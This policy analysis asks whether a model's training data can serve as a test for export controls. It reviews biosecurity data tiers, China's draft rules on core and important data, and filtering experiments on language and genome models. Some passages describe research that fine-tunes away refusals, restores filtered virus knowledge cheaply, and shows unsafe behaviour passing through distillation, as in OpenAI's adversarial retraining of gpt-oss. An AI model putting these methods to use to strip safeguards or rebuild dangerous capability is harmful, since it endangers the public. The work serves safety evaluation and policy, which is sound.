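A government may look at a model's training data for two reasons. Some data, such as laboratory measurements of which mutations help a virus spread, may teach the model something dangerous. Other data, such as precise maps of the power grid, may be information the government wants to keep in the country, and releasing the weights may send part of it abroad. The second worry is realistic because models memorise some of their training data. In 2023, researchers used about $200 of queries to recover more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data word for word.

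A rule against exporting models trained on listed data can aim to prevent dangerous skills or to protect secrets, and each purpose calls for different lists and exceptions. A rule against dangerous skills has to cover public data, because a model can learn from the many virus genomes in public databases. A rule that protects secrets can exempt public data. Deleting names from medical records helps protect the patients, but no similar deletion makes virus data safer. The amount of data also matters differently, because a model usually needs many examples to learn a skill but can reveal a bunker's location from one memorised sentence.

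### The US threshold for biological models

The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used data for the first reason. Its lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", which are strings of letters representing the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. One reason to treat these models separately, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), is that they cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safeguards have to cover access, training data and weights instead.

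Some models were already near or above the lower threshold. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University published in 2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations. The smaller version of Evo 2, the open DNA model, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion DNA letters, which gives 1.0 × 10^23. That is so close to the threshold that whether the developer had to report would depend on how the operations were counted.

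The order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is more than half, but the share depends on how the data is counted. Evo 2 treats each DNA letter as a token, while another DNA model, the Nucleotide Transformer, groups six letters into one token. A training dataset with 6 trillion DNA letters and 3 trillion tokens of ordinary text is two-thirds biological if each letter counts as a token. If six letters count as one token, the DNA comes to 1 trillion tokens, or a quarter of the total, and the lower threshold no longer applies.

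A developer can also dilute the biological share by starting from an open text model. If that model trained on 30 trillion tokens and the developer adds 2 trillion DNA letters, biological data makes up only 6% of the combined corpus, even though the developer added nothing else. With 10 billion active parameters, the extra training alone takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A test that counts only the operations spent on biological data also prevents this kind of dilution.

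The phrase "biological sequence data" is also both too narrow and too broad. It leaves out protein structures and laboratory measurements, and it does not distinguish wheat genomes from influenza genomes.

### Grading biological data by hazard

A more precise rule would distinguish between kinds of biological data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists discussed the safety of their own research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), based on how much each kind of data is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities.

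| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; covers most biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited users |
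| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model cannot easily work out these effects from genomes alone, because cells and organisms are too complex. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences without functional data. If larger models can do this reliably, raw sequences should be placed above BDL-1. Early experiments suggest that leaving virus data out of training makes a model worse at tasks involving viruses.

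The proposal mainly controls data, but it also includes a rule on model weights. Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where they run their code on the data and can take out only checked results. If they train a model there on high-hazard data, the facility would bar them from taking out the raw weights. This rule is an unusually practical training-data test because the facility's operators know exactly what data they supplied.

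An export rule could copy this framework by restricting models trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data. The framework could also make open releases safer in general. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights is less worrying if outsiders cannot get the data needed to fine-tune it for harm. However, the framework applies only to newly created data, so a developer could still train on everything already public, including old data that would belong in the higher levels.

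The present definitions are also too vague for a control list. Each level above zero covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policies for making scientists apply that phrase. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Until the board exists, an exporter would have to guess what a model might learn from a dataset. The levels above zero also cover only viruses, so a model trained on data about bacterial toxins would count as BDL-0.

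Some data would move between levels, because the proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak so that doctors and vaccine developers can get it quickly. A drafter should therefore specify whether the test uses the data's level on the date of training or the date of export. A model trained on this data during the outbreak stays unrestricted afterwards if the rule uses the training date, but can later become restricted without any change to its weights if the rule uses the export date.

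*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, proposes a similar grading of text into three classes. Developers would remove the first class from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it. Only verified scientists with institutional oversight could use the second, and the third would stay open to everyone. An open model cannot limit the second class to verified users, because nobody checks who downloads the model. A drafter would have to decide whether training on that class of content should bring a model under export restrictions.

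### Core and important data in Chinese law

China's draft uses data for the second reason. As 荣智慧 quotes it, the draft would prohibit the export of large models that "provide services after training" on the country's core data. Models trained on important data would be restricted, so exporting them would need a licence. Both tests would apply independently of the draft's thresholds for compute and parameters.

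The two classes come from the Data Security Law of 2021, which describes core data as data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Regulations in force since January 2025 define important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Data can qualify because of its field, the people or region it describes, or its precision and scale. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Measures on Data Security in the Industry and Information Technology Sectors* describes rules that have ranked industrial and telecoms data as general, important or core since 2023. Under those rules, core data differs from important data largely in the severity of the threat, such as a serious threat to national security rather than a threat.

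A national coordination body oversees a catalogue of important data, while ministries and regions draw up detailed catalogues for their own areas. Under Shanghai's trial rules on data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, local regulators organise companies to classify their data, then compile the results and file them with the national body. Jiangsu province's version requires companies to identify and report important data themselves, much as exporters classify their own products.

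Some published lists are quite specific. In *千山叠璋，百川赴海*, 段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describe a list for Beijing's free trade zone that names 198 data items across five fields, including AI training data. For cars, the data classed as important in 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) include the precise coordinates of vehicles near military areas, traffic flows that reflect economic activity, and data on how a region's charging network is running.

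Other entries give a developer little help. The credit-reporting list in 商务部 (2025) covers any important data that the sector's regulator has identified, whether the regulator published the decision or only notified companies. A developer who buys a dataset may not know that the seller received such a notice. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reported in June that the government still planned to develop national standards for identifying important data in carmaking, pharmaceuticals, telecoms and several other industries.

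The lists also change. The Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) added car data that could reveal sensitive locations when combined and analysed. Individually harmless records can therefore count as important data in bulk. This makes sense for AI, since training combines records on a huge scale, but it means a developer cannot classify a corpus one document at a time.

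### Gaps in the Chinese draft

The phrase "provide services after training" fits a company that runs a chatbot better than one that publishes weights. A developer could argue that posting weights for others to run is not a service. A rule meant to cover open models should refer to transferring or publishing the weights.

The draft also leaves ways for training data to leak. Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, and 谢 and 黄 report that lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would need no export licence. But researchers recovered ChatGPT's training data by querying it, and a user with a model on their own device can query it without limit. These exemptions are reasonable for a rule that protects know-how but fit poorly with one that protects data.

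The automatic licence for open-source releases raises the same difficulty. If it covers models restricted for their training data, a developer could publish a model trained on important data after completing some paperwork, even though publication would expose the data more than any private sale. A separate law requires companies to pass a security assessment before sending important data abroad, but it is unclear whether weights that have memorised the data count as the data.

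The government could instead control the data before anyone trains on it. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were considering controls on training data as well as on models. A dataset is easier to classify than a model because an inspector can examine its contents directly. But controlling its export does not stop a domestic developer from lawfully training on it and then publishing the weights.

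### The 0.1% exception

The draft reportedly makes an exception for models if important data makes up at most 0.1% of their training data. That data must also be desensitised, meaning its sensitive details are removed or masked, and further conditions apply. No such exception has been reported for core data, so any amount of it might be enough for a ban.

For a large model, 0.1% is a lot of data. The example model has a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, so the allowance is 30 billion tokens, or 30 million medical records at 1,000 tokens each. A specialised model trained on 10 billion tokens could include only 10 million tokens, or 10,000 records. The exception therefore allows the largest developers to include the most records, and any developer can increase its allowance by adding cheap text from the web.

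The result also depends on whether repeated data counts more than once. Developers often train on their best data several times. If the example model is trained on the 30 billion tokens ten times, they make up about 1% of all the tokens it processes, ten times the limit. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a rule meant to protect secrets should count every pass.

China's 2025 controls on rare earths also used a figure of 0.1%, but Geopolitechs explains that this was a share of value. The rule applied to certain foreign-made goods only if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. Value is a sensible measure for materials with a market price, but a token count measures only length, so it gives a recipe and the coordinates of a substation the same weight if they are equally long.

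The test therefore has to rely mostly on the condition about desensitising. This condition suits personal records, where the sensitive part is usually the person's identity, better than it suits infrastructure data, because a map of the power grid contains no names to remove and is useless without its locations.

### Share, amount or presence

Developers can easily lower the share of listed items in a corpus by adding other data, but restricting every model whose corpus contains any listed item is far too strict for models trained on the web. Every model trained on a site could be restricted because the site hosts a hobbyist's photograph of a military airfield. All large developers would break the rule, and officials would have to choose whom to pursue.

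A fixed amount is usually better than a percentage of the training data. If the limit were 10 million tokens of listed data, a developer could not raise it by adding text from the web, and a large company would have the same allowance as a small one. For biological data, the amount should reflect how much a model needs to learn the relevant skill, which researchers can estimate by experiment. For secrets, no amount is clearly safe, so the drafter could instead list whole datasets, such as a ministry's geographic survey or a hospital network's records. A developer usually knows whether it obtained one of these, even if it does not know what is in every document it downloaded.

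The word "mainly" works best for narrow models. A drafter can use it to identify a protein model, as the 2023 order did, and then apply a stricter test to the data. A test that relies on "mainly" alone allows a general model to be trained on any amount of listed data, as long as the rest of the corpus is larger.

### Fine-tuning and other uses of data

Pooling the data from all stages of training hides what a developer adds at the end. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama for military use fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta had trained Llama on about a trillion tokens. If each record was 500 tokens long, the military data came to 50 million tokens, or 0.005% of the total, far below 0.1%. Yet that data made the model useful for military work. Counting each stage separately solves this problem, because military records made up most or all of the fine-tuning data.

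A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model often doesn't know what data the original was trained on. The rule can exempt that data if the original's weights are already lawfully public, since restricting the modified version would not undo the original's release. The company then has to account only for the data it added.

Data can also shape a model without being part of its corpus. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚易安, 科技日报, 2026) describes a cancer-screening model that the data company Snorkel AI built with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, then refined them by checking the results against 3,200 real records that experts had labelled. Those records were described as validation data, but they influenced the training labels. A rule about secrets can probably ignore such use, because little of the text reaches the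 weights. A rule about dangerous skills should cover it if the developer used the data to steer training, for example by rewarding a model whenever its answers matched laboratory results.

### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that leading Chinese companies are moving from data they produce themselves to bought and synthetic data, as they run short of public text. So a drafter must decide whether to treat text generated by a model the same way as the data that model was trained on.

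If generated text never inherits the restricted status of the data used to produce it, a developer can evade the test by having a model rewrite a million confidential records, training on the rewritten versions and declaring that its corpus contains no important data. If generated text always inherits that status, the restriction spreads almost without limit. 姚易安 reports that large amounts of AI-written text are appearing on the public web, so a single popular chatbot trained on important data could bring most later corpora under the restriction.

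Classifying generated data by its content avoids much of this when the concern is a dangerous skill. Bloomfield and colleagues do this for protein structures. BDL-1 includes structures of viral proteins whether scientists measured them or a model predicted them, and the origin makes no difference to what another model can learn from them.

For secrets, the origin of generated text matters more, but the rule can be limited to origins the developer controlled. It could count generated text if the developer gave listed data to the model that generated it, or if the developer controlled that model and it had trained on listed data. It would leave out text that the developer found on the web or got from a rival's chatbot. The drafter still has to specify how to measure the amount of data. Snorkel AI's method, as 姚易安 describes it, uses programmed rules to expand a small number of real, desensitised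 samples into a large dataset. If 1 million tokens of records produce 1 billion tokens of synthetic ones, counting only the original records gives a share a thousand times smaller than counting the synthetic ones. The smaller figure better reflects the amount of secret information, because the billion tokens hold little more of it than the original million, although the repetition makes memorisation more likely.

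### Corpora that nobody has read

A person reading nonstop would need about 170,000 years to finish 30 trillion tokens. Developers therefore filter their data with software and check samples of the results, but they do not always do this well. 雷峰网's *BAT 集体重做「AI 预训练」，补「脏数据」的坑* reported in September 2026 that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were redoing pretraining because of "dirty data".

Sampling works for checking limits set at a large share of the training data, but poorly for limits set at a small share. CoinGeek reports that a Chinese national standards committee has already barred AI developers from training on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. A check of 4,000 documents from a source at that limit would find about 200 bad ones, enough for a fairly reliable estimate. At a limit of 0.1%, the same check would find about 4. If the true share were 0.2%,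 twice the limit, there would still be about a 10% chance of finding 4 or fewer. No practical sample could show that a corpus contains no listed data at all.

Reviewers also have to recognise listed data, which makes data tests easier to apply to biology than to national secrets. Software can compare a genetic sequence with databases of known viruses, but the coordinates of an unmarked military depot look like any other coordinates. A traffic record may count as important data only when combined with many others.

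If developers are liable for listed data they didn't know about, none can safely publish a model trained on the web. But if only known data counts, they have a reason not to look for it. A drafter can avoid both problems by prescribing a search. A developer who runs it, removes what it finds and keeps the records would comply even if the search missed something. The government can publish the search terms for virus data but often can't for core data, because a precise list of secret sites would itself be secret. In those cases, the government would have to run the search for the developer, who would have to let officials scan its corpus.

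## How far training data predicts dangerous capability

A data test for dangerous ability assumes that a model cannot do what its training data did not cover. The test can miss a model that gained the ability from data nobody listed, or from data a user added after release. It can also needlessly restrict a model that trained on the listed data but still lacks the ability. Several groups have tested the assumption by filtering, or removing chosen material from a corpus before training, and then measuring what the model can still do.

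### Removing hazardous biology from text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the most thorough experiment on language models. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a four-thousandth of 10^26. They trained one model on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions of the same length.

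The filter used a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The strict version discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small text classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. The review took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

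The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

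O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about the removed topics. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguard the team used for comparison.

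O'Brien and colleagues concede that this resistance is modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand. The team expects obtaining the data to be the main obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

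The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well with the abstract, so a search tool could make up for much of what a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read the same pages, so the model would add little. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a job that involves reading and combining hundreds of papers, where a capable model saves the most effort.

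Another safeguard, circuit breaking, is applied after pretraining and disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics. It stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. None of the defences held against further training combined with supplied information.

### Whether larger models need the data less

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering training data worked better as models got larger. The opposite trend would make filtering useless for the models that worry governments most, since a larger model might work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because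 models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability worth measuring.

Researchers trained models on data with medical content filtered out, either by removing whole documents or by removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. The largest model trained without those words and phrases predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew as the models got larger. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

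The gap between 30-fold and 7,000-fold matters for a legal test because data rules list documents and datasets, but useful knowledge also appears in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, which learned basic French from short quotations in them. A developer could truthfully declare that its corpus contains no listed document, but the model could still have picked up some useful knowledge from fragments in other documents.

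If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, better methods also make up for a fixed 30-fold handicap in about three years and a 7,000-fold one in about eight. The handicap could instead keep growing with model size, but nobody has shown that it does so at the scale of today's leading open models, such as Kimi K3, which has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in this experiment.

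### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Genome models allow a more direct test, because developers have already published filtered ones. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded every virus that infects animals, plants or other eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data. The model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, the model produced only random DNA when users prompted it for the excluded viruses.

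Two groups have since examined how much ability the 7-billion-parameter version retained or could regain. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared the model's predictions with 16 sets of measurements on mutations in human viruses. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The released model scored 0.03. After further training it scored 0.16, close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

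Wei and colleagues also analysed the internal values of the released model, Evo 2, instead of its output, and reached 0.16 on a similar test without further training. They concluded that the model had learned something relevant despite the filter. The same analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genomes, did about two-thirds as well, so a good part of that score probably came from the analysis itself. Evo 2 still did clearly better, so testing only its output had understated what it had learned.

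*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On viruses absent from both rounds of training, Evo 2's perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55 after further training on other human viruses. A control version, further trained on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

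Black and colleagues' second test was closer to a worrying use. It measured how well the models predicted which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, again for a virus the model had not been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the released model did no better than guessing, the retrained one scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The retrained model therefore added little marginal risk on this task, since the specialised tool already performed better.

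So a weak ability disappeared and then partly came back. Wei and colleagues say that the model's current abilities are limited and not easy to exploit. Neither group tested whether a retrained model could design a working virus, an ability that matters more than prediction. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, describes how researchers used genome models, after further training, to design harmless working viruses that infect bacteria. Black and colleagues add that average scores may mislead, because someone who wants to cause harm can tolerate many failed designs.

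Wei and colleagues also found that what the model relearned carried over easily to closely related species, but only weakly or not at all to more distant ones. A control list that names single species is therefore too narrow and easier to get around than one that names larger groups of viruses.

### Protein models with and without viruses

Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 without the filter, so we don't know how good it would have been at viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed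 only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering had more effect on larger models. Without a filter, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, it rose by 0.071, about 36% as much, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The gap on viral proteins widens with size because larger unfiltered models learn more about viruses, which the filtered training data barely covers. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in a July 2026 study of language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

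How much training on the listed data matters also depends on the model's size. For predicting mutations, the filter made a significant difference only at 650 million parameters and above. A smaller model trained on viral proteins was hardly better at this task than one trained without them, so restricting it because of its data would have achieved little. Yet even the largest model took only about 6 × 10^21 operations to train, far below the 10^23 at which the revoked US order began to cover biological models.

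Proteins from human-infecting viruses made up only 0.11% of the entries in the training data. Removing them from the 650-million-parameter model's data still had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing 4.8% of entries. A percentage limit such as the 0.1% in China's draft would only just cover them.

One family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the loss, and some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they had more ability to lose there. When the filter removed data on only some families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. This supports the hazard levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data, since controlling a family's data seems to limit what a model learns about that family. It also means each dangerous family needs its own entry.

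Further training on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time and less than half a percent of the pretraining compute, far below the US and EU limits for modified models. Some of the ability returned after further training on permitted data alone, though the filtered model still performed worse than an unfiltered one given the same training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attempt to undo the Deep Ignorance filter would cost about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable data.

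The cost rose with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models. For now, the main protection is limited access to the data, but most data on viral proteins is public. The experiments measured skill with viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert that into a measure of the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain.

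### Abilities and habits that pass through clean data

A filter can remove only the harmful content it recognises, and distillation makes that content harder to recognise because a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from outputs that look harmless. *Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that began with teacher models answering 16,364 science and mathematics questions. Some teachers had learned to accept harmful requests and others to avoid them. The experimenters kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal, and found that training on these answers can still shift a student's behaviour.

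*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that use software tools. Even after filtering, the training data raised the rate of unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, the rate was 20 points higher than in a control group, though results varied widely between training runs. The paper recommends testing the behaviour of both the teacher and student models instead of inspecting the data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

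All three studies concern how a model tends to behave, whereas a data test for dangerous capability is meant to predict what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects the two differently. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part leaves a gap. A tendency such as toxicity or compliance requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any part of the corpus. In two earlier studies they discuss, models whose developers had filtered out toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

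The limited evidence on distilling knowledge fits this explanation. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which student models learned from a teacher model whose developers had suppressed its unwanted knowledge. The students did about as well as models trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that these students had at most 500 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large models. If it does, it supports classifying generated text by its content when the concern is biological knowledge, but inspecting the content will not show whether a student has inherited unwanted behavior.

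Some new training methods make the data test less reliable, because a model trained on the listed data may still lack the dangerous capability at release. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters, which the developer can then remove. A rule based only on training data would restrict such a model anyway, and would give developers no reason to use the method.

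### A condition for release or a certificate of safety

There is a good case for requiring developers to filter training data before they release a model openly. Filtering costs little, does little damage to other abilities, and has lasted longer than any other safeguard tested on open weights. Developers also do it while they still control the model. A filtered model is less dangerous both when users run it unchanged and when they fine-tune it for ordinary work.

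The same experiments show that filtering a model's training data is weak evidence that the model is safe. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filters on open biology models slow or deter misuse but do not prevent it, and that general language models can make the filters easier to reverse. The skill needed to reverse a filter is therefore falling along with the cost.

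A developer's statement that it filtered its data is also of little use without details. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the developer leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training. This filter is reasonable for privacy and decency, but it provides no evidence about the model's weapons-related capabilities.

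Suppose 10 open biology models would be dangerous if trained on unfiltered data, and filtering makes 8 of them harmless at release. If users later restore the ability in half of those 8, filtering has prevented 4 dangerous models, which is well worth an extra 1% of compute. But a government that exempted filtered models from every other check would allow 6 dangerous models while believing it was allowing 2, so filtering works better as a requirement than as grounds for exemption.

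Filtering also hinders research. Black and colleagues point out that a model that understands viruses poorly is less useful for designing vaccines, particularly during a pandemic, when speed matters most. A rule that requires filtering for open release could still allow an unfiltered version that only approved laboratories can use.

### Biology models

Training data predicts ability best in specialised biology models. Removing a virus family from the training data of a large enough model makes the model worse at that family but mostly preserves its other abilities, so training on listed data is a good reason to examine a model before release. The absence of listed data is a much weaker reason to skip that examination. A model that was not trained on the data probably lacks the ability at release, but it may gain the ability through further training if the data is public.

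The test therefore works best for data that is hard to get. If only accredited laboratories hold certain measurements of how viruses spread, an outsider cannot easily add them to a filtered model, so their absence from the training data is stronger evidence of limited capability. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, argues that evaluators should allow for what a model could gain from additional data, and warns that outsiders cannot easily judge models trained on private or state-held datasets. A drafter can partly address these problems by asking, for each kind of listed data, whether the model trained on it and whether a user could obtain it.

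### General language models

For general models, the evidence supports filtering training data more than it supports using that data to decide which models to restrict. Filtering can keep a model from memorising hazardous facts, but these models are valuable because they can use facts they have just read. The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and mostly tested recall or text prediction. None tested a model that can search the web and reason for hours. Such a model could make up for missing facts far better than the models in Deep Ignorance.

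The presence of listed text in the training data is also a poor predictor of dangerous capability. Almost any model trained on the open web has been trained on some hazardous biology, including many models too weak to do anything with it. A rule that restricted general models for having such text in their training data would therefore restrict too many. Treating the absence of such text as a sign of safety would be too reassuring. A drafter can still require developers to filter out the most hazardous material and publish what they removed, without using that information to decide whether a model is restricted.

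### Cyber ability

The data test is weakest for hacking. None of these filtering experiments tested hacking, so this conclusion is inferred from what the skill requires. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one, and a model can get that understanding from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small part of the corpus, it should work poorly on hacking, which draws on a very large part. A developer who removed that part would also lose the model's ability to program, one of the main things customers want.

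Filtering collections of malware and descriptions of known attacks out of the training data might make a model worse at recalling a particular attack, but the attacker can often supply what is missing. Many descriptions of past flaws are public, and the code of the program under attack may be too. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from published security fixes, so the crucial information did not need to be in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness with biology abstracts, and in cybersecurity, supplying this kind of information is a normal part of the job.

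Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, not from documents that anyone could list. A rule could cover the training tasks and rewards, but ordinary debugging exercises may build much the same skill as exercises in attack. A clean corpus is almost useless for predicting how well a general coding model can hack. Training data is still informative about a narrow model fine-tuned on malware, but a purpose test would usually catch such a model anyway.

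## Testing capability directly, or naming models one by one

The most direct way to find out whether a coding model can hack is to test it on hacking tasks. A government could restrict every model that reaches a stated level of danger in such a test, instead of inferring the danger from training compute, intended purpose or training data. Governments can also avoid those proxies without testing for danger. China's draft would restrict models that rank among the world's best, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department named the two models it wanted to restrict.

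### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Evaluators can test a closed model as customers will use it, because the developer keeps control of the safeguards. Users can remove an open model's safeguards. Developers of open models have often reported how reliably their models refuse harmful requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version. A model that contains information on growing anthrax but refuses every question about it gets the same perfect score as a model that lacks the information and responds that it can't answer, even though the first could help a terrorist once someone has trained the refusals away.

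An evaluation of open weights has to remove the model's refusals and then train it in the dangerous skill. The rule also has to state how much the evaluators must spend. Without a stated budget, the test has no definite answer, because an attacker with $50 and one with $5 million can get very different results from the same weights.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

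They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web while working on problems. The training material included public and in-house datasets, along with laboratory protocols to which another OpenAI model, o3, had added errors. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

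The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the human experts' baseline. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of the four in-house tests and below it on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

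Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither the retrained model nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early, and extra training in hacking did little to fix these faults. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges.

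OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's own "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's score.

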